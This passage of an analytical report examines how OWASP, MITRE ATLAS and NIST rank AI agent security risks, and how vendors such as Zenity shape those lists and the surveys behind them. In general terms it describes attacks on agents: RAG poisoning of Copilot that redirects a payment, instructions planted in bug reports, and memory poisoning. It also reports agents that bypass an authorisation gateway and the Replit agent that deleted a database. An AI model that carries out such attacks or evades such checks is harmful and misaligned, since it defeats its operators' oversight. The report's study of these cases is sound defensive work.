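| Misinformation | 20 | 96 | 39 |

Prompt injection ranks first by a small margin, because even a very poor incident score can take at most 25 points off its total. With equal weights, it would score 52 and come last of the three, behind misinformation at 58.

The method of combining the two sources matters as much as the weights. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and a risk that came second in both the vote and the incidents would have ranked above it with a score of 2. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so this method would probably have put that risk first. Prompt injection's position therefore depends on practitioners' strong preference for it and on a scoring method that preserved this preference.

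The result also seems to conflict with a report on agents that OWASP issued two months earlier, whose view Help Net Security summarised in the headline *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The two OWASP documents cover different systems, so they could both be right. But OWASP has not applied its new incident test to the agentic Top 10, and the order of that list still has no comparable check.

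### Does good defence hide prompt injection?

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the gap: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects money companies have already spent on protection.

The reasoning is sound in principle. A town with good flood walls may have few floods and still need the walls. The trouble is that a low count is also what one would see if few attackers were trying, or if attacks succeeded without anyone noticing. The number of public records is roughly

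attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that somebody records

and very different situations can produce the same total. The figures in this table are again invented:

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Few attackers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
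| Unnoticed attacks | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

There is some evidence for OWASP's explanation (the first row). In the replications by Wang and colleagues, prompt injections and similar untrusted instructions caused harm in 0% to 28% of runs, depending on the model, even without added safeguards. In one group of 12 prompt-injection replications, 11 caused no harm with any of the five models. Model developers have evidently made many known attacks harder. But those attacks were already public, and NIST's red team showed that new ones can work far better.

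Other evidence counts against OWASP's explanation. Researchers have publicly demonstrated dozens of successful prompt injections on finished products, so defences are not good enough to prevent working exploits, yet the incident records lack victims. Many early OpenClaw installations were also badly secured, so there should be many cases among their owners if injection were a common criminal method. Companies also spend heavily on preventing data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the incident record.

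Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list and works for the security firm Exabeam, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, the low count can't be due to better models, though it could still be due to safeguards in the software around them.

Research on attackers' habits supports the second row of the table. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. MITRE's evidence labels are consistent with this, since they show that attackers have used about half of the ordinary techniques in real incidents but few of the agent techniques.

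Unnoticed attacks are the most worrying possibility and the hardest to rule out. A successful injection can look like an agent doing its normal work, and missing records can make an attack look like an accident. Classification could also undercount injections. An attack like EchoLeak is both a prompt injection and a leak of private data, so a classifier that chose only one label might file it under the leak. Injections may also be more common among the 1,075 incidents that OWASP could not classify, because recognising one requires a detailed record.

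Several kinds of data could separate these explanations:

- **Blocked attempts.** Companies that filter prompts could publish how many injections they stop, along with the total amount of traffic they check. Strong defence implies many attempts, and lack of interest implies few.
- **Comparisons between similar agents.** If defence explains the low count, poorly protected agents should suffer many more successful attacks than well-protected ones doing the same work. A company that introduces a safeguard in stages could compare the two groups directly.
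- **Decoy agents.** Researchers could let closely monitored agents with fake data read ordinary email and web pages, and count the injections they encounter.
- **A second look at old cases.** Investigators could take a random sample of recorded leaks and harmful actions, and check the original logs for injected instructions.

The Agent Incident Registry can't settle the matter, because 390 of its 487 records contain no information on whether a safeguard worked.

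Even if OWASP is right to rank injection first, it does not follow that a company should spend its next dollar there. In the first two rows of the table above, the same number of attacks succeed. Strong defence against injection is a good reason to keep paying for existing protection, but a company that already filters its agents' inputs may gain more by restricting what they can delete. OWASP's main recommendation is similar. It advises companies to assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. The same restrictions also limit accidents. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's June report uses the Replit deletion to illustrate this.

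### What an incident report should record

Better incident reports would help with most of these disputes. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. They mainly argue that an agent's failure unfolds over many steps, so describing one input and one output is not enough.

They recommend keeping the full sequence of messages, tool calls and intermediate results, together with everything the model could read at the time, in a form that nobody can alter undetected. An investigator could then see whether outside text redirected the agent, which distinguishes goal hijacking from goal drift in Cisco's taxonomy. A report should also list what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and where any outside data came from. Otherwise, it may be impossible to trace a false memory planted weeks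 earlier.

For both autonomy and tools, the experts distinguish what the design allowed from what happened. An agent may have permission to use twenty tools but use only three, or its designers may have intended a person to approve each step when nobody did. An incident report should state which user or agent requested the action, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call. These details would show whether an agent misused a sound tool, a malicious tool misled a sound agent, or somebody had given the agent too much access. OWASP has separate categories for these cases, but analysts often have to guess which one applies. When several agents work together, the report should include the messages they exchanged, because the combination can fail even when each part works as intended.

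The scheme is preliminary, and the paper does not test it on a set of real incidents. It also focuses on attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that their description of the agent could also be used for accidents, but a reporting system designed around attackers might collect less information about events like the Replit deletion, which cause a good part of the recorded harm.

Detailed reports also carry risks. Logs can contain personal data and trade secrets. An attacker who knows the reporting rules might design an attack that won't be reported, or attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should publish. For published reports, they suggest little free text and standard categories broad enough that many incidents share each one. But broad categories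 would make the public data less useful for deciding whether a taxonomy needs finer ones.

The law requires much less than the experts recommend. The European Union's AI Act has rules on keeping logs for at least six months, but it does not require the logs to include tool calls, memory changes or delegation between agents. Six months may also be too short to catch an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, though an amendment has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to report depends on harm, so a company that found a flaw like EchoLeak but no victims would not have to report it under that article.

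Another European reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems* that the duty is not aimed at excessive agency, which had just risen to third place on OWASP's list. The Act mainly covers flaws that attackers exploit, and when an agent deletes a database with permissions it legitimately holds, there may be no such flaw.

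Companies may also stay silent about incidents to protect their reputation or trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where the law provides for both compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects those who report from punishment. A similar system for agents could collect near misses as well as disasters. Calculating a failure rate would still require companies to report how many agents they run and how much work those agents do.

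## How far vendors shape the public taxonomies

Incident data has so far played only a small part in deciding what goes on the public lists. Most of those decisions rest on the judgment of people, many of whom work for security vendors. Vendors influence each publisher differently: MITRE has adopted attack techniques that a vendor proposed, OWASP relies on vendors for money and volunteers, and NIST asks vendors for comments before it writes guidelines.

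### How Zenity's techniques entered ATLAS

In October 2024 Zenity, a start-up that sells security for AI agents, launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open list of techniques for attacking AI assistants and agents. Its research group, Zenity Labs, said the project began as a way to make sense of the group's own attacks. Microsoft had first responded to these attacks by blocking the particular prompts the researchers used. The researchers thought this helped little, because an attacker can easily find other prompts, so they set out to describe how attackers behave instead.

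Zenity built its matrix on top of ATLAS, so the influence ran in both directions. Anyone could propose changes to the matrix, but few people seem to have followed the project, and ATLAS offered a much larger audience. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Agents Attack Matrix* (2024) records 38 stars, which are user bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, as of June 2025.

MITRE added Zenity's techniques to ATLAS in three groups. The first came in March 2025, when Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* announced eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study. In the case study, a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details. Copilot gives the attacker's account number and cites a legitimate-looking file, so the user pays the attacker.

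Zenity and MITRE developed several of the new techniques by breaking this attack into steps. An attacker finds out which documents the assistant searches ("Gather RAG-Indexed Targets"), plants a false document among them ("RAG Poisoning"), and manipulates the citation to make the answer look trustworthy. One demonstration against one product can produce several entries, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much evidence a vendor contributed.

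The second group, 14 techniques and sub-techniques added in autumn 2025, was the first to focus on agents. MITRE credited Zenity in its update notes for that release, which list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques. Zenity's announcement includes all but one of them.

Zenity announced the third group, of five techniques, in early 2026. It also helped write up a case study on SesameOp, malware that receives its commands through an OpenAI service, based on research Microsoft had already published.

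### What MITRE changed

The table compares Zenity's published descriptions of five techniques with the July 2026 version of ATLAS.

| Entry | Zenity's description | ATLAS in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Attackers alter a model's memory so that the change lasts into later chats | Nearly the same first sentence, plus an explanation of how prompt injection can plant a memory |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Attackers hide instructions with tiny text, matching colours or hidden web-page code | Also covers instructions in image pixels, file metadata and encoded text |
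| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Attackers place harmful or false content where an agent will use it, which can include phishing | Covers only data that a tool retrieves, with separate entries for hostile websites and for tools that falsify their own results |
| AI Service API | Attackers exploit the services that agents depend on, for stealth and spying | Covers one method: hiding commands to a compromised system in normal traffic to an AI service |
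| AI Agent Clickbait | Attackers lure AI browsers into unintended actions | Also covers other agents that operate a computer |

For some entries, such as the one on memory, MITRE kept the idea and added detail. Zenity published its descriptions when ATLAS adopted the techniques, so the matching sentences don't show who wrote them first. MITRE and Zenity may have drafted them together.

MITRE made larger changes to the entry on poisoned tool data. Zenity's description could cover almost any hostile content that reaches an agent, but in the current ATLAS entry MITRE explains which cases belong under other entries. MITRE last revised the entry in July 2026, eight months after creating it, and labels the technique "feasible", the lowest of its three levels of evidence.

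MITRE also left out some of Zenity's claims of novelty. Zenity calls AI Agent Clickbait "a new class of attack", but the ATLAS entry only describes what the attacker does. Zenity presents AI Service API as an agent technique, whereas MITRE tags it as relevant to predictive and generative AI as well. These changes show that MITRE edits what vendors give it. They are weaker evidence of how it chooses techniques, because MITRE can word an entry carefully and still have picked it over a more important risk.

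### How much of ATLAS came from Zenity

Zenity's announcements name a little under half of the ATLAS entries that apply only to agents. The table counts techniques and sub-techniques numbered AML.T0050 to AML.T0115 in the July 2026 data.

| Entries counted | Total | Named by Zenity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply only to agents | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| Apply only to agents, created before 2026 | 14 | 12 | 86% |
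| Apply only to agents, created in 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Apply to agents, whether or not they also apply to other AI | 65 | 30 | 46% |

ATLAS also has four lower-numbered agent-only entries, none of which appear in Zenity's announcements. Including them reduces the first share to 12 of 27, or 44%. The last share would also fall, because many of the lower-numbered entries apply to every kind of AI.

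Zenity influenced ATLAS most when ATLAS began to cover agents. MITRE has since added entries on subjects such as poisoned tools and attackers who deploy their own agents. Zenity doesn't claim credit for any of these in its three announcements, though it may have helped with some of them.

The share of entries that Zenity named is only an estimate of its influence, because Zenity's research drew partly on other people's published work and MITRE adapted the results. The total of 30 may also be one too low, because the March 2025 announcement mentions four sub-techniques but names only three. The fourth is probably "System Prompt", which ATLAS lists under the same technique with the same creation date.

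Judging by MITRE's evidence labels, Zenity mainly contributed attacks that researchers had shown to work. Of the 30 entries it named, 25 are "demonstrated", four are "realised" and one is "feasible". Of the other 35 entries in the same range that apply to agents, 11 are "realised". This is roughly what one would expect from a company whose researchers break into products. The difference may not mean much, though, because a few incidents can account for several labels.

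In the ATLAS data, none of the 30 entries refers to Zenity. To find out where a technique came from, readers have to look through old release notes and company blogs. Naming the proposer in each entry would be an easy improvement.

Zenity is an unusually well-documented case, but other vendors have shaped ATLAS too, including Microsoft, which helped MITRE to launch it.

### OWASP's sponsors

Vendors give OWASP money as well as ideas. In November 2024, OWASP launched a sponsorship programme for its work on generative AI because the OWASP Foundation could provide only limited resources (OWASP, 2024). Its three levels were Gold, Silver and Corporate, the last for companies that already sponsored OWASP as a whole.

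All eleven of the first sponsors sell security products or services. Two of them, Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, also publish their own taxonomies. The other nine were Snyk, Synack, Securiti, Mend.io, Lasso Security, Prompt Security, PromptArmor, Pangea and Lakera.

There are now two levels, with annual prices that depend on the sponsor's size, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* page:

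| Size of company | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Start-up with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* page offers sponsors logo placement on the website and on every document the project produces, a page about the sponsor, joint webinars, event discounts, and badges for their own marketing. It does not offer a vote on the contents of the lists, and it states that sponsorship "does not impact project governance". The money goes toward the project's running costs and some of its research, including a data collection programme.

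OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project that publishes guidance on AI security, offers sponsors more. Its listed benefits include a chance to take part in developing "global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". Sponsors may have no more say than unpaid volunteers, but advertising participation as a benefit makes it harder to argue that the project keeps its funding separate from its content.

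*OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors* (2025) named companies such as Trend Micro and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and two announcements in 2026 brought the number of named sponsors to 31. Even if all 31 had paid the top price in the same year, the project would have received about $1.1 million. That would matter a great deal to a volunteer project but little to a large vendor, given that Zenity alone has announced a $125 million funding round.

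Several sponsors have since become part of larger firms. In March 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) listed five "sponsor alumni" that other companies had bought:

| Former sponsor | Buyer |
|---|---|
| SPLX | Zscaler |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike |
| Calypso AI | F5 |
| Lakera | Check Point |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne |

Pangea, Lakera and Prompt Security were among the OWASP project's first eleven sponsors. OWASP presented the purchases of these companies as a sign of its frameworks' "foundational role" in shaping the AI security market. The purchases don't establish that role, since the buyers may have wanted only the start-ups' technology or staff. But the remark suggests that the project regards growth in its sponsors' industry as its own success.

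Acquisitions also reduce the number of separate companies taking part in the project. Under OWASP's terms, if a larger company buys a sponsor, the annual fee rises to match the combined company's size.

### Who leads the OWASP project

Vendors probably influence OWASP more through their employees' time than through sponsorship. The table is based on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Core Team Member* page, CyberRisk Alliance's *Evgeniy Kokuykin* profile, Sotiropoulos's slides and OWASP's announcements.

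| Person | Role at OWASP | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Wilson | Founder of the Top 10 for language-model applications; board member | Exabeam, a security firm |
| John Sotiropoulos | Co-lead of the agentic Top 10; board member | DeepCyber.AI |
| Evgeniy Kokuykin | Co-lead of the Agentic Security Initiative | HiveTrace, which makes safeguards and testing tools for AI |
| Rock Lambros | Core team | Zenity |
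| Dmitry Raidman | Core team | Cybeats, a software supply-chain security firm |
| Helen Oakley | Core team; co-leads work on agents | SAP |
| Ron Del Rosario | Core team | SAP |
| Jason Ross | Core team | Salesforce |
| Bryan Nakayama | Co-lead on threat intelligence | UnitedHealth Group |

At least four of these nine people work for firms that sell security products. SAP and Salesforce sell business software and have to secure it, while UnitedHealth, a health insurer, mostly buys security. Sotiropoulos also wrote guidance for the British government and represented OWASP in a consortium that NIST's AI safety institute set up. The leadership is more varied than the list of sponsors. Scott Clinton, the project's chair, has board and advisory roles with several technology companies, but SC Media's profile, *Scott Clinton*, doesn't name them.

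Lambros's roles show how closely a vendor and a public project can be connected. He is Zenity's director of AI standards and governance, and he founded RockCyber, the consultancy that reported that prompt injection ranked low in OWASP's incident data. He has also coordinated the Agent Control Standard with Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, who co-created it. The standard defines points at which security software can inspect an agent's actions and enforce rules while the agent runs.

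A Business Wire release describes the Agent Control Standard as vendor-neutral and states that no single company owns or controls it. The standard has since become part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, according to the project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page. Zenity could benefit if every agent maker provided such inspection points, but so could its competitors and customers. An open standard is better for buyers than a private one that works only with Zenity's product.

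### Products alongside the risks

OWASP also publishes guides to the products that vendors sell to address the risks on its lists. Its AI Security Solutions Landscape, for which Clinton leads research, covers vendors and tools for each stage of developing and running an AI system. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) introduced an expanded, interactive version called the AI Security Solutions Directory, with a separate view for agents.

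OWASP's product directory helps buyers who have read the Top 10 find out what is available. It also gives vendors a direct commercial interest in the wording of the Top 10, because a new risk category can become a new product category. OWASP's announcements do not explain how products qualify for the directory or whether anyone tests them, so buyers should treat it as a list of suppliers and not as a recommendation.

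Vendors themselves connect OWASP's risk lists to commercial products. On the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Industry Recognition* page, a Cisco executive says organisations can use the landscape to find products that "protect against the Top 10". A product manager at the security company HUMAN lists several of the agentic risks and then promotes the company's AgenticTrust product for governing agents. These are ordinary marketing statements, but OWASP, which wrote the list, publishes them on its own website.

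### How strong are OWASP's safeguards?

The agentic Top 10 had a public draft, more than 100 contributors and an expert review board, which help protect it from control by a single company. The board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025).

The public draft lets competitors and independent researchers object to a category that seems designed for one product. Having many contributors makes it hard for any one firm to dominate. But neither does much to correct a bias that most participants share. If most contributors work on stopping attackers, for example, adding fifty more from the same industry won't bring much more attention to accidents.

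The review board is the best protection against a shared bias, because some of its members come from institutions that don't sell security products. OWASP does not describe what the board changed or whether it could have blocked the list, so outsiders can't tell how much it mattered. The project's 30,000 members add little protection, because that figure is its LinkedIn following, not the number of people who review drafts.

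Readers who want to check a particular entry would benefit most from a record of who proposed it, who objected and how the project settled the disagreement. Contributors could also declare their employers there.

### Who answered NIST's request

NIST's process is easier to inspect because NIST publishes each response under the sender's name. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive comments and link to about 70 of the organisations that responded.

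Security specialists such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Lasso Security are only a small part of that group. It also includes model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), Cisco, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, eleven trade associations, several university groups and the California Privacy Protection Agency. Businesses and their associations outnumber everyone else. People whom agents might harm, such as employees and consumers, have few obvious representatives.

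The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. Amazon and Microsoft wanted this, but so did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Many respondents also ranked indirect prompt injection as the main threat. CrowdStrike, Perplexity and others argued that at least one safeguard must apply fixed rules outside the model, because attackers can get around its own defences.

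Some of the more specific proposals resemble what the respondent sells:

| Respondent | Proposal | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Treat agents as "first-class digital identities" | Managing identities and logins |
| GoDaddy | A naming service for agents based on web domains | Selling web domains |
| Elastic | A security centre that monitors agents and isolates suspicious ones | Search and monitoring software |
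| Nielsen | "Data Nutrition Labels" that describe where data came from | Audience data |

A company is likely to recommend the kind of solution it understands, and all four proposals could be good. Some requests are also harder to explain as sales pitches. Microsoft and Anthropic both told NIST that the government's definitions of a security incident do not fit harm caused by an agent that was authorised to act. A new definition could lead companies to report accidents like the Replit deletion, and those reports would not obviously help either firm sell more agents.

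Wallsten and Lam think one company is unlikely to capture NIST's guidelines, because the respondents work on many different parts of an agent and no part of the market is concentrated enough for one firm to set the terms. They are more concerned about the effect of choosing a particular technical design. If NIST adopted one company's approach to agent identity, every other firm would have to build for it, and that company would gain a lasting advantage.

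Making the guidelines voluntary might not prevent this. Courts could use a NIST standard to judge whether a company had been negligent, and government buyers and insurers could require it. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only respondent to raise the competition problem directly. It warned that small developers could be shut out if NIST assumed everyone had the resources of the largest technology companies.

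NIST has summarised the responses but has not yet published the resulting guidelines, so the docket shows what vendors requested but not whether NIST adopted their requests.

### Expertise and borrowed authority

Vendors are probably involved in the public taxonomies because they have much of the expertise. Zenity's researchers had attacked real assistants and organised their methods before ATLAS had techniques specifically for agents. If MITRE had waited for academics or criminals to supply the same material, defenders would have gone without it in the meantime. A public body that refused help from vendors would also lose people such as Wilson and Kokuykin, who do much of the work on OWASP's lists.

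A more critical explanation is that vendors' categories gain authority by passing through a neutral organisation. A manager who would distrust a list from Zenity may accept the same techniques from MITRE. This authority has commercial value for Zenity, which encourages buyers to judge it and its competitors by a standard it helped write. In a post about its 2026 contributions, Zenity advises buyers to ask whether vendors match their products to ATLAS, and calls such alignment "a procurement signal".

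Zenity uses OWASP's list in a similar way. Its page *The OWASP GenAI Security Project presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications* offers a free guide, describes the risks as "formalized" by OWASP, and promises steps for reducing them with Zenity's platform. Adoption by a public body can also affect how companies test their systems. MITRE (2026) reports that its Secure AI project has begun developing simulated attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots.

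An attack technique can be real, well documented and useful for defenders to know about, and also profitable for the firm that named it. Vendor involvement alone therefore doesn't show that a public list is distorted, since experts with nothing to sell might have chosen the same entries. Evidence of distortion would have to come from the pattern of choices, for instance if MITRE regularly accepted weakly supported techniques from vendors while rejecting better-supported ones from universities. Outsiders could check for this if MITRE published the proposals it declined, with its reasons.

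The vendor and public taxonomies contain largely the same attacks, but some of this agreement comes from the same people working on both, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be. Zenity supplied many of the agent techniques in ATLAS, a lead author of Microsoft's taxonomy sat on OWASP's review board, and Cisco contributed to OWASP's lists.

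## Whether a firm's products predict the risks it stresses

Many security firms have written guides to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Every guide covers the same ten risks, so differences in emphasis come from the firms.

Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, published *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* promotes Prisma AIRS, a broad security platform. Shah wrote *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* for Aikido, which scans code and the packages it depends on. Howroyd (2026) wrote *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* for NeuralTrust, which sells testing software, guardrails and a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. Modalavalasa (2025) wrote *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* for Straiker, which sells automated red teaming and guardrails. Meiri (2026) wrote *The OWASP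 Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI. Meiri's piece discusses OWASP's older list for language-model applications.

| Guide | What the firm sells | What the guide stresses | Remedy it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | Login and authorisation | Agents that borrow people's credentials or trust each other blindly | A separate identity for each agent, short-lived permissions, approval on the user's phone |
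| Palo Alto Networks | Security platform | All ten risks | Scanning of inputs and tools, limits on permissions, continuous monitoring |
| Shah (Aikido) | Code and package scanning | The first five risks, which overlap with Aikido's research | Finding leaked passwords, excessive permissions and vulnerable packages |
| Howroyd (NeuralTrust) | Testing, guardrails, gateway | Goal hijacking and identity abuse | Attack tests before launch, then checks on every tool call |
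| Modalavalasa (Straiker) | Red teaming, guardrails | Chains in which one risk leads to another | Continuous red teaming and blocking |
| Meiri (Akamai) | Firewall for AI | Attackers who probe an assistant before attacking it | A detector for probing |

Every guide's remedy includes the vendor's own product. This is weak evidence of distortion, because the guides are partly advertisements and six hand-picked documents cannot show how the industry behaves. Contradictions between the guides, or between a guide and the list it describes, are more revealing.

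Auth0 and Palo Alto Networks draw opposite conclusions from the same ten risks. Auth0 calls an identity layer the best way to stop goal hijacking and tool misuse. Palo Alto Networks tells security chiefs that identity controls, gateways and static permissions "no longer describe how these systems operate". Each firm plays down a simpler alternative to its own product, as the incentive view predicts. Their detailed advice is much more similar. Both firms, like Shah and Howroyd, recommend narrow permissions and human approval for dangerous actions. Shared expertise explains this agreement better than the firms' products do.

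Meiri's post shows the clearest sign of a commercial slant. It says that hidden context exposure, the leaking of an assistant's instructions, tools or permissions, has "greater prominence" in OWASP's 2026 list. OWASP widened the category but moved it down from seventh place to eighth. The same post announces that Akamai will soon offer a detector for attackers who look for this information. The risk is real. Akamai studied more than 170 working assistants, and Microsoft's red team independently found that such leaks helped in many of its most damaging attacks. Akamai's interest in the risk therefore fits either the evidence or a commercial motive, but the claim about its prominence fits only a commercial motive.

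Howroyd, NeuralTrust's head of search-engine marketing, writes that every risk on the list has a documented real-world incident behind it. That overstates the evidence, because OWASP's leaders named an event for only six of the ten.

In two of the guides, the vendors acknowledge more limits to their products than commercial interests alone would predict. Auth0 says identity software cannot stop supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution or cascading failures at their source, but still calls identity the most important tool for limiting the damage. Shah says that Aikido does not aim "to claim full agentic vulnerability coverage".

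Aikido's research also shows why a firm's products and expertise are hard to separate. The company found that attackers could plant instructions in bug reports and proposed code changes, which AI tools in automated software workflows then read. If those tools held powerful credentials, the attacker could steal secrets or alter the code. Aikido sells a product that scans these workflows, so it was well placed both to find the problem and to profit from it.

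### Risks that the guides neglect

The guides do cover failures without an attacker, mostly when discussing rogue agents. Modalavalasa describes agents that "optimize themselves into harmful behavior", and Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that the threat may be the agent itself. But several of Palo Alto's remedies assume an attacker, such as blocking contact with servers that criminals use to control compromised machines. That would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a database, though the limits on permissions that the guide also recommends might have. Palo Alto Networks' earlier post *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* (2025) blames excessive permissions more directly and explains that busy administrators approve them by default.

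None of the six guides recommends keeping backups, even though Jason Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback. Auth0 has an item called "Quarantine and Rollback", but it describes only how to withdraw an agent's credentials. The omission fits the view that firms stress the risks their products address, but it could also reflect professional habit, since security teams often regard backups as another team's job.

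The guides pay even less attention to harm to outsiders. In most of their examples, the company that runs the agent loses its own data or money. The closest to an exception is Auth0's example of an agent that suggests changing a drug dosage, which could hurt a patient. None of the guides discusses anything like Microsoft's example of a scheduling agent that gives some employees worse hours. Maschmeyer and colleagues found a similar gap in threat reports, which gave little coverage to attacks on civil society.

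The guides also contain little about weaknesses in security products. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, warned that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt (Fortune, 2026). He recommended continual testing and updates, which gives vendors more to sell but also means buyers cannot treat a guardrail as a finished solution.

A security product can also become a target. Howroyd mentions that attackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, and that users downloaded the affected versions about 47,000 times in three hours. He presents this as a supply-chain risk but doesn't mention that NeuralTrust also sells a gateway. A gateway that handles every request, or an identity service that issues every credential, would be very valuable to an intruder.

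In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) is franker about the limits of such products. He built a gateway that decides whether an agent may carry out each action. He reports that agents in his tests sometimes bypassed an external gateway because they still had built-in tools for files, commands and web access, and used those instead.

His diagnosis still matches his product. He attributes seven of the 11 failures in an earlier red-teaming study to identity or authorisation, but he includes any case in which the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and then did something no authorised person had requested. By that definition, EchoLeak would be an authorisation failure, although OWASP uses it as an example of goal hijacking. Both labels are reasonable, but they support the case for different products.

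### Surveys and the 88% figure

Vendors' surveys also tend to find problems related to what the sponsor sells. Okta, which sells identity management, reports in *Global CISO Insights 2026* that 81% of security chiefs worry about excessive AI access. The identity firm Strata commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which examines problems with managing agents' identities. Docker, whose containers isolate programs, concludes that companies lack confidence in their ability to isolate agents. Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* that 96% of security leaders find such defences significantly helpful.

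The respondents may all have answered sincerely. A sponsor influences a survey mainly by choosing its questions, because respondents can report only the problems they are asked about. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) observes that most research in the field finds a gap between how fast companies deploy agents and how well they protect them. The gap may well exist, but agreement among many surveys is weaker evidence for it when their sponsors sell protection.

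The best-known figure comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents and APIs. It reported that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident related to an AI agent in the past year. According to IT Brief UK, the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 senior technology staff, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain.

Gravitee's published 88% is hard to interpret because it does not separate confirmed incidents from "suspected" ones. A firm that lost customer data and a firm where someone once suspected an incident because of an odd log entry would both count. "Related to" is also vague, since the agent need not have caused the incident.

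Other surveys produced very different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security research, ran two in spring 2026 with different sponsors. In the survey sponsored by Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent. In the one sponsored by Token Security, another security company, the figure was 65% of 418 respondents, according to *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026). Token Security describes the 65% as covering incidents with an "AI agent or autonomous workflow", which is broader. VentureBeat's figure, which included near misses, was 54% of 107 respondents.

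| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Experienced or suspected security or privacy incidents related to agents | 88% |
| Token Security | Incidents involving an agent or an autonomous workflow | 65% |
| VentureBeat | Incidents and near misses | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Security incidents involving an agent | 47% |

Chance cannot explain the difference between the top two. With a random sample of n people, of whom a share p say yes, the usual margin of error is

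1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives about 2 percentage points for Gravitee and 5 for Token Security, but their results are 23 points apart, so most of the gap must come from the wording and the choice of respondents. The newsletter item *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident*, from No-Code IRL, shows how much the wording can matter. It splits what appears to be VentureBeat's 54% into 18% with confirmed incidents and 36% with near misses, though it credits the figures to Gravitee.

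Gravitee's claim that large firms use three million agents is an extrapolation. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains the calculation, which multiplies the number of large businesses in Britain and the United States by the average number of agents that respondents reported:

(8,250 + 77,000) × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million

A few respondents with unusually many agents could greatly raise that average. Gravitee says that 47% of agents are neither monitored nor secured, while CSO Online gives 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have swapped the supervised and unsupervised shares. An unmonitored agent is not necessarily about to "go rogue", though Gravitee's announcement suggests it is.

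Rory Blundell, Gravitee's chief executive, told CSO Online that the research began with the hypothesis that businesses were behind in governing their agents, and that the results validated it. The company then used the findings to launch a gateway for agents. By June, Gravitee was reporting a total of 7,239,650 agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*). A survey of 750 executives cannot support a total that precise.

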